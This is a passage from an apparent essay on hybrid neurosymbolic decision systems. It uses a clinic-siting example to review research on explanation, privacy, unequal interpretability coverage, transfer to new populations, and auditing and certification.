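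The label also covers very different methods. Stan notes in *Symbols and Neurons* that research on symbolic explanation mixes methods that extract rules from a finished network, methods that inject knowledge into a network, and designs that are hybrid from the start. Extracted rules describe the network and may describe it wrongly, whereas the clinic's additive rule makes the choice itself.

### What people do with a readable model

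Experiments can test whether people understand a trace. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Within each experiment, the apartments and the model's predictions were the same in every condition, and only the presentation differed. In the first three experiments, some participants saw the model's formula and others only its output, and the model used either two features or eight. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

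In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were much better at predicting the model's output, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations (converted from the published test statistics). But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, although most people would have done better on ordinary apartments by following the model.

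The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula values it at $700,000 more than an apartment of the same size with one bathroom, which is absurd. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. The effect was roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, much smaller than the gain in predicting the model's output.

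Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment itself, and the other two experiments fit this explanation. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and the harm disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, it came back, except among those who saw a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the full eight-feature formula did worst at predicting the model's estimates, following the model and estimating prices themselves.

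I think readable formulas can still help people find errors. The researchers came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and looking for a case it would get wrong. A resident who first sees the clinic's trace at a public meeting is in the participants' position, while a campaigner who can spend a week on it is closer to the researchers. The council could help the resident by asking how she would use each site before showing her the scores, and by pointing out anything unusual about her neighbourhood.

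A small recent experiment is more encouraging about lay people. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), 42 people predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a readable model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. The participants' average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered 48% of questions about the model's behaviour, compared with 20% for guessing. When asked to find the range in which the model went badly wrong, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a fixed page of questions and answers.

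Everyone in that experiment saw the explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the improvement. The participants also knew that the model was flawed, practised on 16 cases with feedback, and presumably had some idea of when people ride bikes. Even so, they failed to locate the error two times out of three.

Baer and colleagues tested whether faithfulness itself helps. They showed 200 people graphs of a value changing over time and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each graph. A highlighted stretch of the graph was supposed to show what the AI had used. The highlight overlapped with the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

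The accuracy of the explanation mattered, but it was not enough. Even with perfectly correct highlights, only some people predicted the AI's decisions much better than chance. Some of those who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. A resident like that could correctly predict that her neighbourhood will lose again next year and still raise the wrong objection at the meeting. People's ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, which is a problem for the many studies that rely on such ratings.

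In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people who received explanations as rules rated their own performance at 53 out of 100, compared with 34 without explanations, and reported less mental effort. That is a benefit to users but weak evidence of understanding.

Reviews of the wider literature don't settle whether explanations help. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance on average, though the effect seemed to depend on the type of explanation, the task and the user's expertise. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people and an AI together did better than the AI alone, but explanations added nothing significant beyond the AI's confidence scores. I think explanations can help, but without testing, a designer's belief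 that a particular explanation is clear is very weak evidence that it is.

A test for the clinic could ask residents to predict the chosen site from the scores. Marking the answers right or wrong would be crude, especially with many options. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 86 people predicted an AI's next move in a board game with 36 squares, and proposes giving partial credit according to how highly the AI rated the predicted move. The clinic test could give partial credit according to each site's total score. A resident who predicts B (16 points) has understood the system a little better than one who predicts C (15), although both are wrong.

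### Does knowing the rule make a group decision seem fairer?

The experiments so far concern predictions about apartments, bikes and graphs. *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation* (Barile, Draws and colleagues, 2023) studied explanations of the aggregation rule itself. In the first of two preregistered studies, 399 people saw how four friends had rated three restaurants.

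| Restaurant | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Each participant then saw a recommendation from one of five rules. The additive rule picks restaurant B, the least-misery rule picks A, and the most-pleasure rule picks C. Some participants got no explanation, some got a short one (the restaurant "achieves the highest total rating"), and some got a detailed one. They rated how fair the recommendation was, whether the group would agree on it, and whether its members would be satisfied.

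The explanations made no significant difference to any of the three ratings, but the choice of rule did. People rated the most-pleasure rule worst on all three, and they thought the least-misery rule was fairer than approval voting or choosing what the majority likes. A second study, with 288 people, six rules and four kinds of group, including one with a lone dissenter, again found no benefit from explanations.

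An earlier study by Tran and colleagues reported that explanations of the additive and majority rules did most to increase perceived fairness. But its participants rated how much the explanation helped, and none of them saw a recommendation without one. Barile and colleagues separated the explanation from the recommendation, so their result is more convincing. However, their participants were outsiders judging an imaginary group with the full table of ratings in front of them, so many could have seen why restaurant B won without needing an explanation. Barile and colleagues' first study was also designed to detect a medium-sized effect and could have missed a small one.

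The explanations may not have failed, either. Restaurant C pleases only Alex, and an accurate explanation of the most-pleasure rule shouldn't make that look fair. A council that hopes the trace will win neighbourhood 3 over will probably be disappointed. The trace might still help residents find a mistake or argue for another rule, but these studies didn't test whether it does.

### What an explanation reveals about other people

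An explanation of a joint decision is partly about other people, so explanations for groups have privacy as an extra goal, as Barile and colleagues note. Several of their own detailed explanations name the members who gave a particular rating, which would be awkward among real friends.

An explanation that leaves out names can still reveal how individuals voted. Suppose the system tells the four friends only the totals. Alex sees that restaurant C scored 8, and he knows that he gave it 5. The other three must have given it 3 points between them, and the lowest possible rating is 1, so Alex knows that each of them gave it 1. If the system used approval voting and reported that restaurant B had three ratings above 3, Alex, who gave it a 1, would know that everyone else had rated it above 3. In a group of two, any published sum reveals the other person's rating.

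Some rules make it harder to explain a decision without revealing one person's preferences. Under the least-misery rule, an honest explanation of why A beat B is that B would have left someone with a score of 1. Anna, Sam and Leo each know that it wasn't them, and friends who know Alex's tastes will guess that it was Alex.

Publishing every household's score could expose private information if an aid agency's scores depend on illness, debt or a violent partner, because people in a village could work out whose score is whose. The agency could instead give each household its own score, the reasons for it, the rule, and the lowest score that received aid. A refused household could then challenge its own score, and would learn little about anyone except perhaps the household at the cut-off. But it could not check whether the agency had scored its neighbours correctly, and an error there may be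 why it was refused. Someone with access to the whole list would have to check those scores on its behalf.

The intermediate values that make a hybrid easy to explain also make it easy to reveal private information about people. The risk is smaller for the clinic, because its scores describe neighbourhoods rather than individuals. A map of predicted illness could still embarrass a neighbourhood's residents, but they can hardly judge the decision without it.

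### Who gets the readable decision

Some systems give only part of the population a decision that anyone can read. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) describes models in which a gate sends each case either to a simple set of rules or to a black box, and calls the share of cases sent to the rules the model's transparency. In the clinic system, by contrast, every case passes through both a learned part and a rule. The gated design is attractive because the rules can handle the easy cases with little loss of accuracy, while the black box handles the rest.

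A high average can hide a large gap. If two groups are the same size and the rules cover 90% of one and 30% of the other, the model's transparency is 60%. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measure this gap. For a group p, let IC_p be the share of its members whose cases go to the rules. The interpretability coverage disparity is then

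ICD = maxₚ IC_p − minₚ IC_p,

which is 0.6 in this example.

They print a model for predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend that shows how easily such a gap arises. It has three rules:

- A defendant aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend.
- A defendant aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes will reoffend.
- A defendant aged 30 or over with one to three prior crimes will not reoffend.

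Cases that match none of the rules go to a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees. No defendant under 24 can match any of the rules, so these defendants never get a decision that they or their lawyers can read.

To find out how common such gaps are, Jabbar Zare and colleagues trained models with four methods on three datasets, covering about 7,200 Florida defendants, 49,000 people in a census income file and 208,000 in an employment survey. For each method and setting, they retrained the model on 1,000 random resamples of the data and kept the models whose accuracy was close to the best. They then compared coverage by age, gender and race.

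They found substantial gaps in nearly every case. In several, the disparity was close to 1, meaning the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. The gaps were usually largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. In the models that one method produced from the Florida data, the rules generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of the other racial groups.

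The researchers reduced the gaps by changing two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a disparity above 0.05 in training. On new data, the disparity fell considerably, with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. In many settings, the change also reduced differences between groups in the predictions themselves.

The correction left arbitrariness towards individuals about the same. If a share f of the equally good models sends a person's case to the rules, that person's arbitrariness score is 1 − 2|f − ½|, which is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they split evenly. Many people had high scores when both parts of the model were in regular use. Whether these people can read the reasons for a decision depends on which of the equally good models training happens to produce.

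Equal coverage is also a weak goal on its own. A model that sends everyone to the black box has a disparity of zero, so a developer could close the gap by taking readable decisions away from the better-served group. An agency should therefore report each group's coverage as well as the disparity, and set a minimum coverage that every group must meet.

The clinic council could create a gap of this kind without any gate. Suppose neighbourhoods 1 and 2 have good records, and a short published formula predicts their benefits well. Neighbourhood 3 has patchy records, so the council uses a neural network there. The trace would still show nine scores and three sums, but residents of neighbourhood 3, who have the most reason to ask, could not follow their scores back to the records as residents of neighbourhoods 1 and 2 could.

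## Transferring a system to another population

Suppose a second town, also with three neighbourhoods, wants to use the clinic system. Premise 5 of the argument for structure is that the system's builders can reuse its parts. It contains three separate claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

- Accuracy: the whole system predicts about as well in the second town as a system trained there would.
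- Replacement: builders can swap or retrain one component and keep the rest.
- Acceptance: people in the second town accept the value judgements that the first town built in, such as adding up the scores.

### Transfer loss

Transfer loss measures how much accuracy is lost by using a system trained elsewhere. It is the error of that system minus the error of a system trained on the target population, both measured on the target population. If the first town's models miss the true benefits in the second town by 1.8 points on average, and models trained on the second town's own records miss by 1.3, the transfer loss is 0.5 points. The second town can weigh this loss against the cost of collecting its own records. If it has very few records, the loss may be negative, meaning that the borrowed models do better than any it could train itself.

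A small transfer loss does not make a system good. A system that gives every site a 5 in every town is useless, yet its transfer loss is zero. The second town therefore needs to know the system's error as well as its transfer loss.

### Changes to one part and changes to several

The argument for structure seems strongest when only one thing changes. Suppose a housing estate for retired people opens in neighbourhood 3 of the first town. Few of the new residents drive, and only site B is on their bus route. The council retrains the model for neighbourhood 3, and the model's prediction for site B rises from 5 to 8, so B now wins. The other two models and the additive rule stay the same. An end-to-end network has no part that corresponds to neighbourhood 3, so the council would probably have to retrain the whole network.

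If the bus company redraws every route in town, journeys will differ from those in all three models' training records, and retraining only one model will not be enough. Moving the system to a second town is more like this case, because the residents, the roads and the way clerks keep records all change at once.

Replacing one part can also disrupt parts that nobody changed. Suppose a contractor supplies a new model for neighbourhood 3 whose scores are twice as high, giving the three sites 2, 10 and 6 instead of 1, 5 and 3. Nobody's benefit has changed, but the totals are now 19, 21 and 18, and the choice moves from A to B. A point from the new model represents half as much benefit as a point from the other two, so the sum no longer makes sense. To make a part replaceable, its designers have to fix the units of its output as well as the output's name.

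### Predicting choices in new populations

Some of the most careful evidence on accuracy comes from experiments with gambles. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) uses 44 samples of people who said what guaranteed sum they would consider as good as a given lottery. Someone might say, for example, that a 50% chance of $10 was as good as a guaranteed $3. The paper compares two black boxes (a random forest and a kernel regression) with two economic models, expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory. Expected utility theory uses a single number to represent how much people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory also allows for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains.

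When the researchers trained and tested on the same sample, both black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 samples, but by small margins. Prospect theory's average error was 1.06 times the random forest's. The researchers then trained each method on one sample, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error any of the methods could reach when fitted to the test sample itself. Over the middle 90% of pairings, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often transferred well, but its bad cases were much worse than prospect theory's.

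The economic models did better than the black boxes when the lotteries changed, but not when only the people changed. Andrews and colleagues tested this with 30 samples from different countries, nearly all of which had faced the same 27 lotteries, and found that the range of transfer errors was indistinguishable between the two kinds of model. This result does not support the explanation that flexible methods transfer worse because they learn the quirks of one group of people.

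One of their examples shows why. The only training case is a 50% chance of $10, which people value at $3. The new case is a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, which people value at $11. Expected utility theory, with risk aversion estimated from the old lottery, predicts a little under $11 for the new one. A decision tree trained on the same case predicts $3. But if people in another country value the old lottery at $4, both methods still predict $3 and are wrong by $1.

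The gap was largest after very narrow training. In three of the samples, every lottery had the same prizes and only the probabilities varied. When training used one of these samples, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times in the other pairings. Training on three samples instead of one narrowed the gap.

For the second town, this suggests comparing the two towns' records before considering how their residents differ. If journeys in the first town took 5 to 40 minutes and some in the second take 90, a benefit model with a sensible formula for travel time will probably do better than a black box. If the journeys are similar but the second town's residents care less about travel, the formula won't help. The structure that helped in these experiments was inside the predictor. The clinic system's explicit part is a rule applied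 after the predictions, and adding up nine scores doesn't make them more accurate in a new town.

At least one result concerns a decision closer to the clinic. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) cites work by Gechter and colleagues on cash payments to families that meet government conditions. In that work, models built on a stated account of how people choose gave better policy recommendations in new contexts than black boxes did. Liang, who also co-wrote the lottery study, warns that more evidence is needed to show how widely such results hold.

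### Larger problems under the same rule

Research on neurosymbolic systems has mostly tested a different kind of change, in which the problem gets larger but the same rule still applies. Marra and colleagues list several successes. Neural Logic Machines trained on small sorting and graph problems could also solve larger ones. Systems that train neural and symbolic parts together learned to add short numbers and could then add longer ones, and they learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks and could then solve it with more. They handled these larger problems better than the neural networks used for comparison.

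The clinic system would have the same advantage if the town gained a fourth neighbourhood. The additive rule can sum four scores as easily as three, whereas a network built to take in three neighbourhoods' records would need a new design or at least new training. But unlike a 7, which means the same thing in a long number as in a short one, a missed appointment may not mean the same thing in another town. Marra and colleagues call for research on how much such benefits depend on the encoded knowledge still being valid in the new setting.

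### Large models trained on many experiments

The most serious evidence against the need for structure is Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models that specialists designed for particular tasks. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gave a higher probability to what people chose.

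| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Random guessing among three options would score 1.10, so the cognitive model in the third row had learned almost nothing that carried over to that task. The task was only partly new to Centaur, because its training data included similar tasks with two options and with more than three. The last row is more impressive, because the researchers had deliberately left every study of logical reasoning out of the training data. All these figures are errors on the new tasks. The loss from transfer is unknown, because nobody trained a version of Centaur on those tasks for comparison.

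Centaur's performance is consistent with the lottery results. The random forest in the lottery comparison was trained on a single sample, usually of a few thousand answers, and its disadvantage shrank when it was trained on three samples. Training on a very wide range of cases seems to give some of the benefit of a good formula, because fewer new cases fall outside the range of the training data.

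Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 models smaller than Centaur, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. For new people in familiar experiments, all 14 beat the best model without this training, but only three did so on 18 unfamiliar experiments. Size mattered a great deal for the unfamiliar experiments and hardly at all for the familiar ones. Adding more participants to the same experiments brought diminishing gains, and Oh and Gobet think a greater variety of experiments would help more. By analogy, builders who want a clinic model to work in new towns should probably look for records from more towns before they look for more records from the same town.

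*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025), a critique of Centaur, also tested it on an unfamiliar task in which people sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. A structured model designed for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur played by itself, it made many more errors than people do, often sticking to the old rule.

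Predicting someone's next choice from their earlier ones is much easier than simulating their behaviour from the start. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a model that just repeats a person's last choice. It predicts quite well in a task where people rarely switch, but when it generates choices on its own, it tends to repeat the same one even after that choice stops being rewarded. They found a similar weakness in Centaur even on tasks of a kind it had trained on, whereas Binz and colleagues had reported realistic simulations on one of the same tasks. The second town needs something closer to simulation, because it wants to know how residents would use a clinic that doesn't exist and so has no earlier visits to give the model.

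### Rules that only shape the training

Structure can also help a system transfer even when the finished system has no readable parts. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) start with a Bayesian model, which assumes that people weigh possible rules and favour short ones. They use it to generate artificial examples, train a network to imitate it, and then tune the network on real human answers.

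One of their tests comes close to measuring transfer loss directly. It used two studies in which people learned to sort objects of different shapes, colours and sizes into two categories. The researchers tuned one network on the earlier study, of 113 adults, and another on part of the later study, in which half the participants were aged 60 to 87. They then tested both networks on participants from the later study whose data they had not used for tuning.

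| Training | Log-likelihood on the later study (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Human answers only | −5,926.5 |
| Bayesian model only | −5,565.7 |
| Bayesian model, then answers from the earlier study | −5,331.1 |
| Bayesian model, then answers from the later study | −5,298.7 |

With the negative log-likelihood as the error, the transfer loss is 5,331.1 − 5,298.7 = 32.4. Tuning on the later study improved on the Bayesian model by 267 points, and tuning on the earlier study achieved 88% of that improvement, even though the two studies differed in participants, instructions and presentation. The network that learned from human answers alone did worst, which suggests that starting from the rules helped the tuning.

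This is good evidence for the accuracy claim, though it covers only one pair of studies in one direction. It does not support the replacement claim, because the finished system is a single network and tuning may have changed the rules it started with, so a council could not replace one rule with another.

### Replacing one part and keeping the rest

In principle, many social theories are well suited to replacing one part and keeping the rest. Liang describes them as having two stages, in which measurements give the value of some concept and the theory then specifies how that concept leads to an outcome. For example, a theory of how news spreads through a village takes the network of who talks to whom as given. A researcher who applies it to another village can keep the theory and map the new network. The clinic system has the same two stages, with nine benefits as the concepts that connect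 them.

Psychologists have built hybrid models of how people learn from rewards. *Predictive and Interpretable* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2023) started with a classic model and replaced its parts with neural networks one at a time. The data came from 965 people who played a game in which they chose repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs. In one version, a network replaced the formula for updating an option's value after a reward. The network had the same inputs and output as the formula, so the researchers could compare the two directly. They found that people barely raised their opinion of an option they already valued little, whatever it paid. The best hybrids predicted choices about as well as an unrestricted network.

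That shows a part can have a fixed place in a model and still be learned from data. But Eckstein and colleagues fitted each version to the same game and tested it on other players of that game. They did not take a part fitted to one population and put it into a model fitted to another, which is what the second town would do.

A system can be transferred to another population in two ways, and both can go wrong. The first is to keep the network and change the rule, as the housing office did when it opened its programme for disabled people only. Marconato and colleagues warn that badly grounded concepts may not transfer, and only 4 of the office's 27 possible assignments still worked after the change. The lottery and Centaur results do not help here because they concern final predictions, and the housing office's were perfect.

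The second is to keep the rule and change the network, which can fail if the parts have adapted to each other. The household-need model, for example, had learned an adjustment that made up for its underestimates of older people's health problems. If a new town installs a more accurate health component but keeps the adjustment, the system will overrate the need of every household the adjustment applies to. Hand corrections can cause the same error, and how often they do depends on the population. If 2% of households in the first town are affected, a trial there may look safe on average, but the same corrections would do widespread harm in a retirement town where half are affected.

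Builders can avoid both problems by training the parts separately and giving each output a checked meaning and fixed units. They lose some of the convenience of training everything together, and they still have to retest the whole system each time they replace a part.

End-to-end systems have fewer parts that can be replaced for a new population. In Centaur, the closest thing to a replaceable rule is the written instruction at the start of each task. Neuroscience News reported on a critique in which researchers told Centaur to "Choose Option A", but it kept giving the answers it had learned in training. Oh and Gobet found a compatible result in their smaller models, which kept 84% of their advantage over guessing when the instructions were missing. These models did depend on the rest of the text, and their predictions became worse than chance when the researchers hid what people had seen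 and what feedback they had received. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. This means that Centaur has no stated mechanism to carry over or exchange, though it doesn't show that Centaur would be inaccurate in a new population.

The weakness may be specific to models trained to imitate people in experiments, since the general-purpose models Du tested followed whichever rule the prompt named. Changing a sentence in the prompt can be enough to replace a rule that simple.

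Some recent systems combine a formula for a group with an adjustment for each person. This design seems well suited to transfer, because one could keep the formula and redo only the adjustment. *Personalized Decision Modeling* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, ATHENA. A language model proposes formulas for how a demographic group values its options, and ATHENA keeps the one that best fits the group's choices. The language model then turns the formula into a written profile of each person, revises the profile against that person's recorded choices, and uses it to predict what they will do.

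| | Both stages | Group formula only | Personal profile only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel choices of 500 people in Switzerland | 81.3% | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Vaccination choices of 300 people | 73.5% | 60.7% | 54.3% |

Both stages contribute to accuracy, although each figure comes from a single run. But removing a part doesn't test what happens when it is replaced, and Zhao and colleagues did not adapt a formula learned in one population to people in another. Some pieces of formula recurred across groups, which hints that they might be reusable. One of them, in the vaccination data, multiplied the square root of age by trust in government and science. The effect of replacing the formula is also unclear, because the language model makes the final prediction and can depart from the formula.

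### Carrying over a value judgement

ATHENA's formulas describe what people choose, while the council's additive rule determines whose gain outweighs whose loss. The second town could predict all its residents' choices perfectly and still not know whether they would accept that rule. Suppose two of its neighbourhoods already have a doctor and the third has none. Residents who would accept adding up the scores between equally served areas may think it wrong to do so here. The experiments on lotteries, card sorting and travel do not test this, because they all measure whether predictions match behaviour. The council has to ask the people who would live with the result whether they accept the rule.

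A named rule lets the second town check the rule separately from the predictions. Suppose its past councils followed the least-misery rule, and it tests an end-to-end network trained on the first town's additive decisions. In a case like the original clinic table, the network picks A where the second town's council chose B. This counts as an error and adds to the transfer loss, even if the network would have judged every benefit correctly. With the hybrid, the town can substitute its own rule and rerun the test, and any remaining errors must come from the predictions.

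A component that looks factual can also contain value judgements. Suppose the first town's benefit score counts one treated illness as equal to 10 hours of saved travel. A site that saves 100 hours and treats 2 illnesses then scores 120, and beats a site that saves 40 hours and treats 6, which scores 100. If an illness counts for 20 hours, the second site wins by 160 to 140. A town that adopts the benefit model also adopts this conversion rate, perhaps without any council member having seen it. The new town can easily change the rate if the designers published the conversion as a separate formula. But if they trained the model directly on benefit scores that officials had assigned, the rate is somewhere in the network's weights, and the town would need new scores and new training to change it.

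## What an outside auditor can check

The second town could use the first town's benefit model for years without noticing that it counts one treated illness as 10 hours of travel. An outsider with the right access might notice it. Premise 6 of the argument for structure is that outsiders can check the parts of a hybrid system.

An audit needs a stated standard, access to the system or its records, a test that compares the system with the standard, and the power to act on the result. For the clinic, the standard might be that the council must choose the site with the largest total benefit, using predictions accurate to within two points. An auditor with the nine scores can redo the sums, but to judge the predictions they also need the three models and the records from places where clinics have already opened. A journalist could do all this and publish the result, but only a court or regulator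 could make the council decide again.

A system can therefore be easy to audit against one standard and impossible to audit against another.

### Auditing without explaining, and the reverse

Suppose a housing office uses an end-to-end network that nobody can interpret. The standard allows priority rates for eligible applicants from two districts to differ by at most 5 percentage points. An auditor samples 400 applicants from each district whom caseworkers have independently judged eligible. The network gave priority to 312 in the first district (78%) and 264 in the second (66%). The gap is 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 18, so the auditor can conclude that the office has almost certainly broken the standard without knowing why the network treats the districts differently.

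Suppose a food charity gives its last parcels to whoever has waited longest. Everyone in the queue understands the rule and could explain any decision made under it. But the volunteers don't write down when people arrive or who gets a parcel, so by the next morning nobody can check whether they followed the rule.

### An audit of the housing office

The housing office's earlier system was a hybrid in which a rule gave priority to anyone a network classified as disabled or homeless. An auditor could check it as follows.

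The auditor first checks that the logs match the live system, because the office might show the auditor a newer version of the network or a log with missing entries. The auditor can draw 200 cases from the decision letters that applicants received, find each one in the log, and rerun its file on the live system. The sample has to come from the letters because one drawn from the log can't reveal missing entries. If all 200 cases match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all cases fail to match.

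Seck's system makes its log harder to falsify by linking the entries in a hash chain, in which each entry includes a code computed from the entry before. Anyone who later changes an entry breaks the chain from that point on. The chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. An office that controls the whole log could also change an entry and recompute the codes to hide the change, unless an outsider holds a copy of the latest code.

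An auditor can also use logs to check whether staff and software followed the required procedure. In the drug-company system that Rombach and colleagues describe, the person who investigates a manufacturing fault is not allowed to approve the remedy, and an auditor could check this for every case. It is more important to know whether the remedy addresses the cause of the fault, but no formal test can determine that. Rombach and colleagues see this as a general trade-off, since the checks that software can verify completely tend to catch few problems.

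The second step is to test the learned component on cases that independent assessors have labelled. A random sample may contain too few of the cases that matter. If 2% of applicants are disabled but not homeless, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. If the network misses the disability in 4 of those 20, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The auditor should collect more such cases, even if that means searching the files for them.

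Next, the auditor compares the rule with the policy it is supposed to express. The rule has only four possible inputs, so the auditor can try them all. It is harder to check that the rule's terms mean the same thing in the policy and in the training labels. Suppose the council's policy counts people in temporary accommodation as homeless, but the guide that staff used to label the training files does not. The office would then turn these people away even though the code matches the policy word for word.

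The auditor should also confirm that the system enforces the rule when it makes a decision. Marra and colleagues distinguish between enforcing a rule and encouraging a network to follow it by penalising violations in training. A network trained with penalties may still break the rule on new files. An and Du warn that such soft constraints can fail silently.

The last step is to test the outcomes of the whole system, for example by comparing the two districts as before. The test should include people who never reached the system. An auditor who visits a few shelters and asks who applied and what happened may find applicants whose files the office lost.

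An end-to-end network permits some version of every step:

| Step | Hybrid | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Match the logs to the running system | Compare files, both values and decisions | Compare files and decisions |
| Test on labelled cases | Measure errors for "disabled" and "homeless" separately | Measure errors in the decision |
| Compare the rule with the policy | Read the rule and try all four inputs | Alter files and see whether the decisions follow the policy |
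| Test outcomes | Compare groups | Compare groups in the same way |

The difference is largest in the third step. For example, a council might want a rule under which no neighbourhood can gain by exaggerating its needs. An and Du's review describes a measure of this called regret, the most that one participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same:

Regretᵢ = max over false reports v̂ᵢ of uᵢ(v̂ᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ),

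where vᵢ is participant i's true report, v₋ᵢ stands for the other reports, and uᵢ is how well i fares under the resulting decision.

Suppose the three neighbourhoods report their own scores for the clinic sites. If neighbourhood 3 honestly reports 1, 5 and 3, the additive rule picks site A, which is worth 1 to it. If it instead claims that site B is worth 10, B's total rises to 21, which beats A's 18, and neighbourhood 3 gets a site worth 5. Its regret is 4, so the additive rule fails this standard. An auditor can calculate this by hand from the rule. With an end-to-end network, as with a learned voting rule, the auditor could only try false reports one after another, and failing to find one that benefits a neighbourhood would not prove that none exists.

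A hybrid gives an auditor more to check, provided the office hands over the network, the intermediate values and the rule. If the office publishes only a list of decisions, an auditor can check no more of the hybrid than of an end-to-end network.

### Certifying parts and wholes

Certification means showing, by proof or by testing, that a system meets a standard. Certifying each component does not show that the whole system is sound.

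Suppose the housing office has one network for disability and another for homelessness, and each wrongly reports its condition in 5% of people who don't have it, the most the standard allows. The rule gives priority if either condition is reported, so if the two networks' errors are independent, 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of people with neither condition will get priority. With seven qualifying conditions, the figure would be about 30%. This happens even though every network meets the standard and the rule matches the policy. If the number of homes is limited, these errors push people who do qualify further down the list.

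A standard may also apply to a series of decisions. The additive rule could correctly put ten facilities in a row outside neighbourhood 3, because the other two neighbourhoods together always gain slightly more. If the council has promised every neighbourhood a fair share over ten years, it has broken that promise, but an auditor who checks each decision separately will find nothing wrong.

Marra and colleagues say that determining when guarantees about components extend to the whole system is an open research problem. When nobody can certify the whole system, they suggest certifying individual components, proving limits on the probability of failure, or giving a guarantee that holds only in specified operating conditions. The housing office could, for example, calculate the 9.75% in advance and set a stricter limit for each network.

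Even a proof about the whole system covers only what the specification says, and only if the system's information is correct. A shield, for example, is an explicit layer that checks each proposed action and blocks any that breaks a rule. An aid agency could use one to reject every plan that gives a household less than 1,800 calories per person per day. If a plan provides 8,000 calories a day for a household recorded as having four members, or 2,000 each, the shield approves it. But if the record is out of date and six people live there, each gets about 1,330. The proof that no approved plan breaks the rule still holds, but only for the household as recorded. Even with accurate records, a household could get food its members can't eat, because the rule covers only calories.

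Reasoning shortcuts are an extreme case of misread inputs. In an example from Marra and colleagues, a network required only to make the first two of three handwritten digits add up to the third can read every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. A certificate that the rule always holds would be true but wouldn't show whether the network reads the digits correctly, so the auditor also needs labelled cases.

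### A simulated care home

In *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026) tested a design in which a language model assesses people and explicit rules change the policy. They simulated a care home with 30 residents over 200 days. Each resident has a loneliness score from 0 to 1, which tends to drift back towards a personal baseline and falls when the resident meets other people. The home can hold social events for everyone and arrange visits to residents whose loneliness exceeds a threshold.

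Every seven days, a small language model (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) assesses the lonelier residents. For each one, it outputs a level of risk, the main cause, and how urgently the resident needs social events or visits, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system averages these scores and applies fixed rules to the averages. If the average urgency of visits exceeds 0.75, the loneliness threshold for visits falls by 0.02, to a minimum of 0.4, and the chance that an eligible resident gets a visit rises by 0.05, to a maximum of 0.5. A similar rule governs the intensity of social events.

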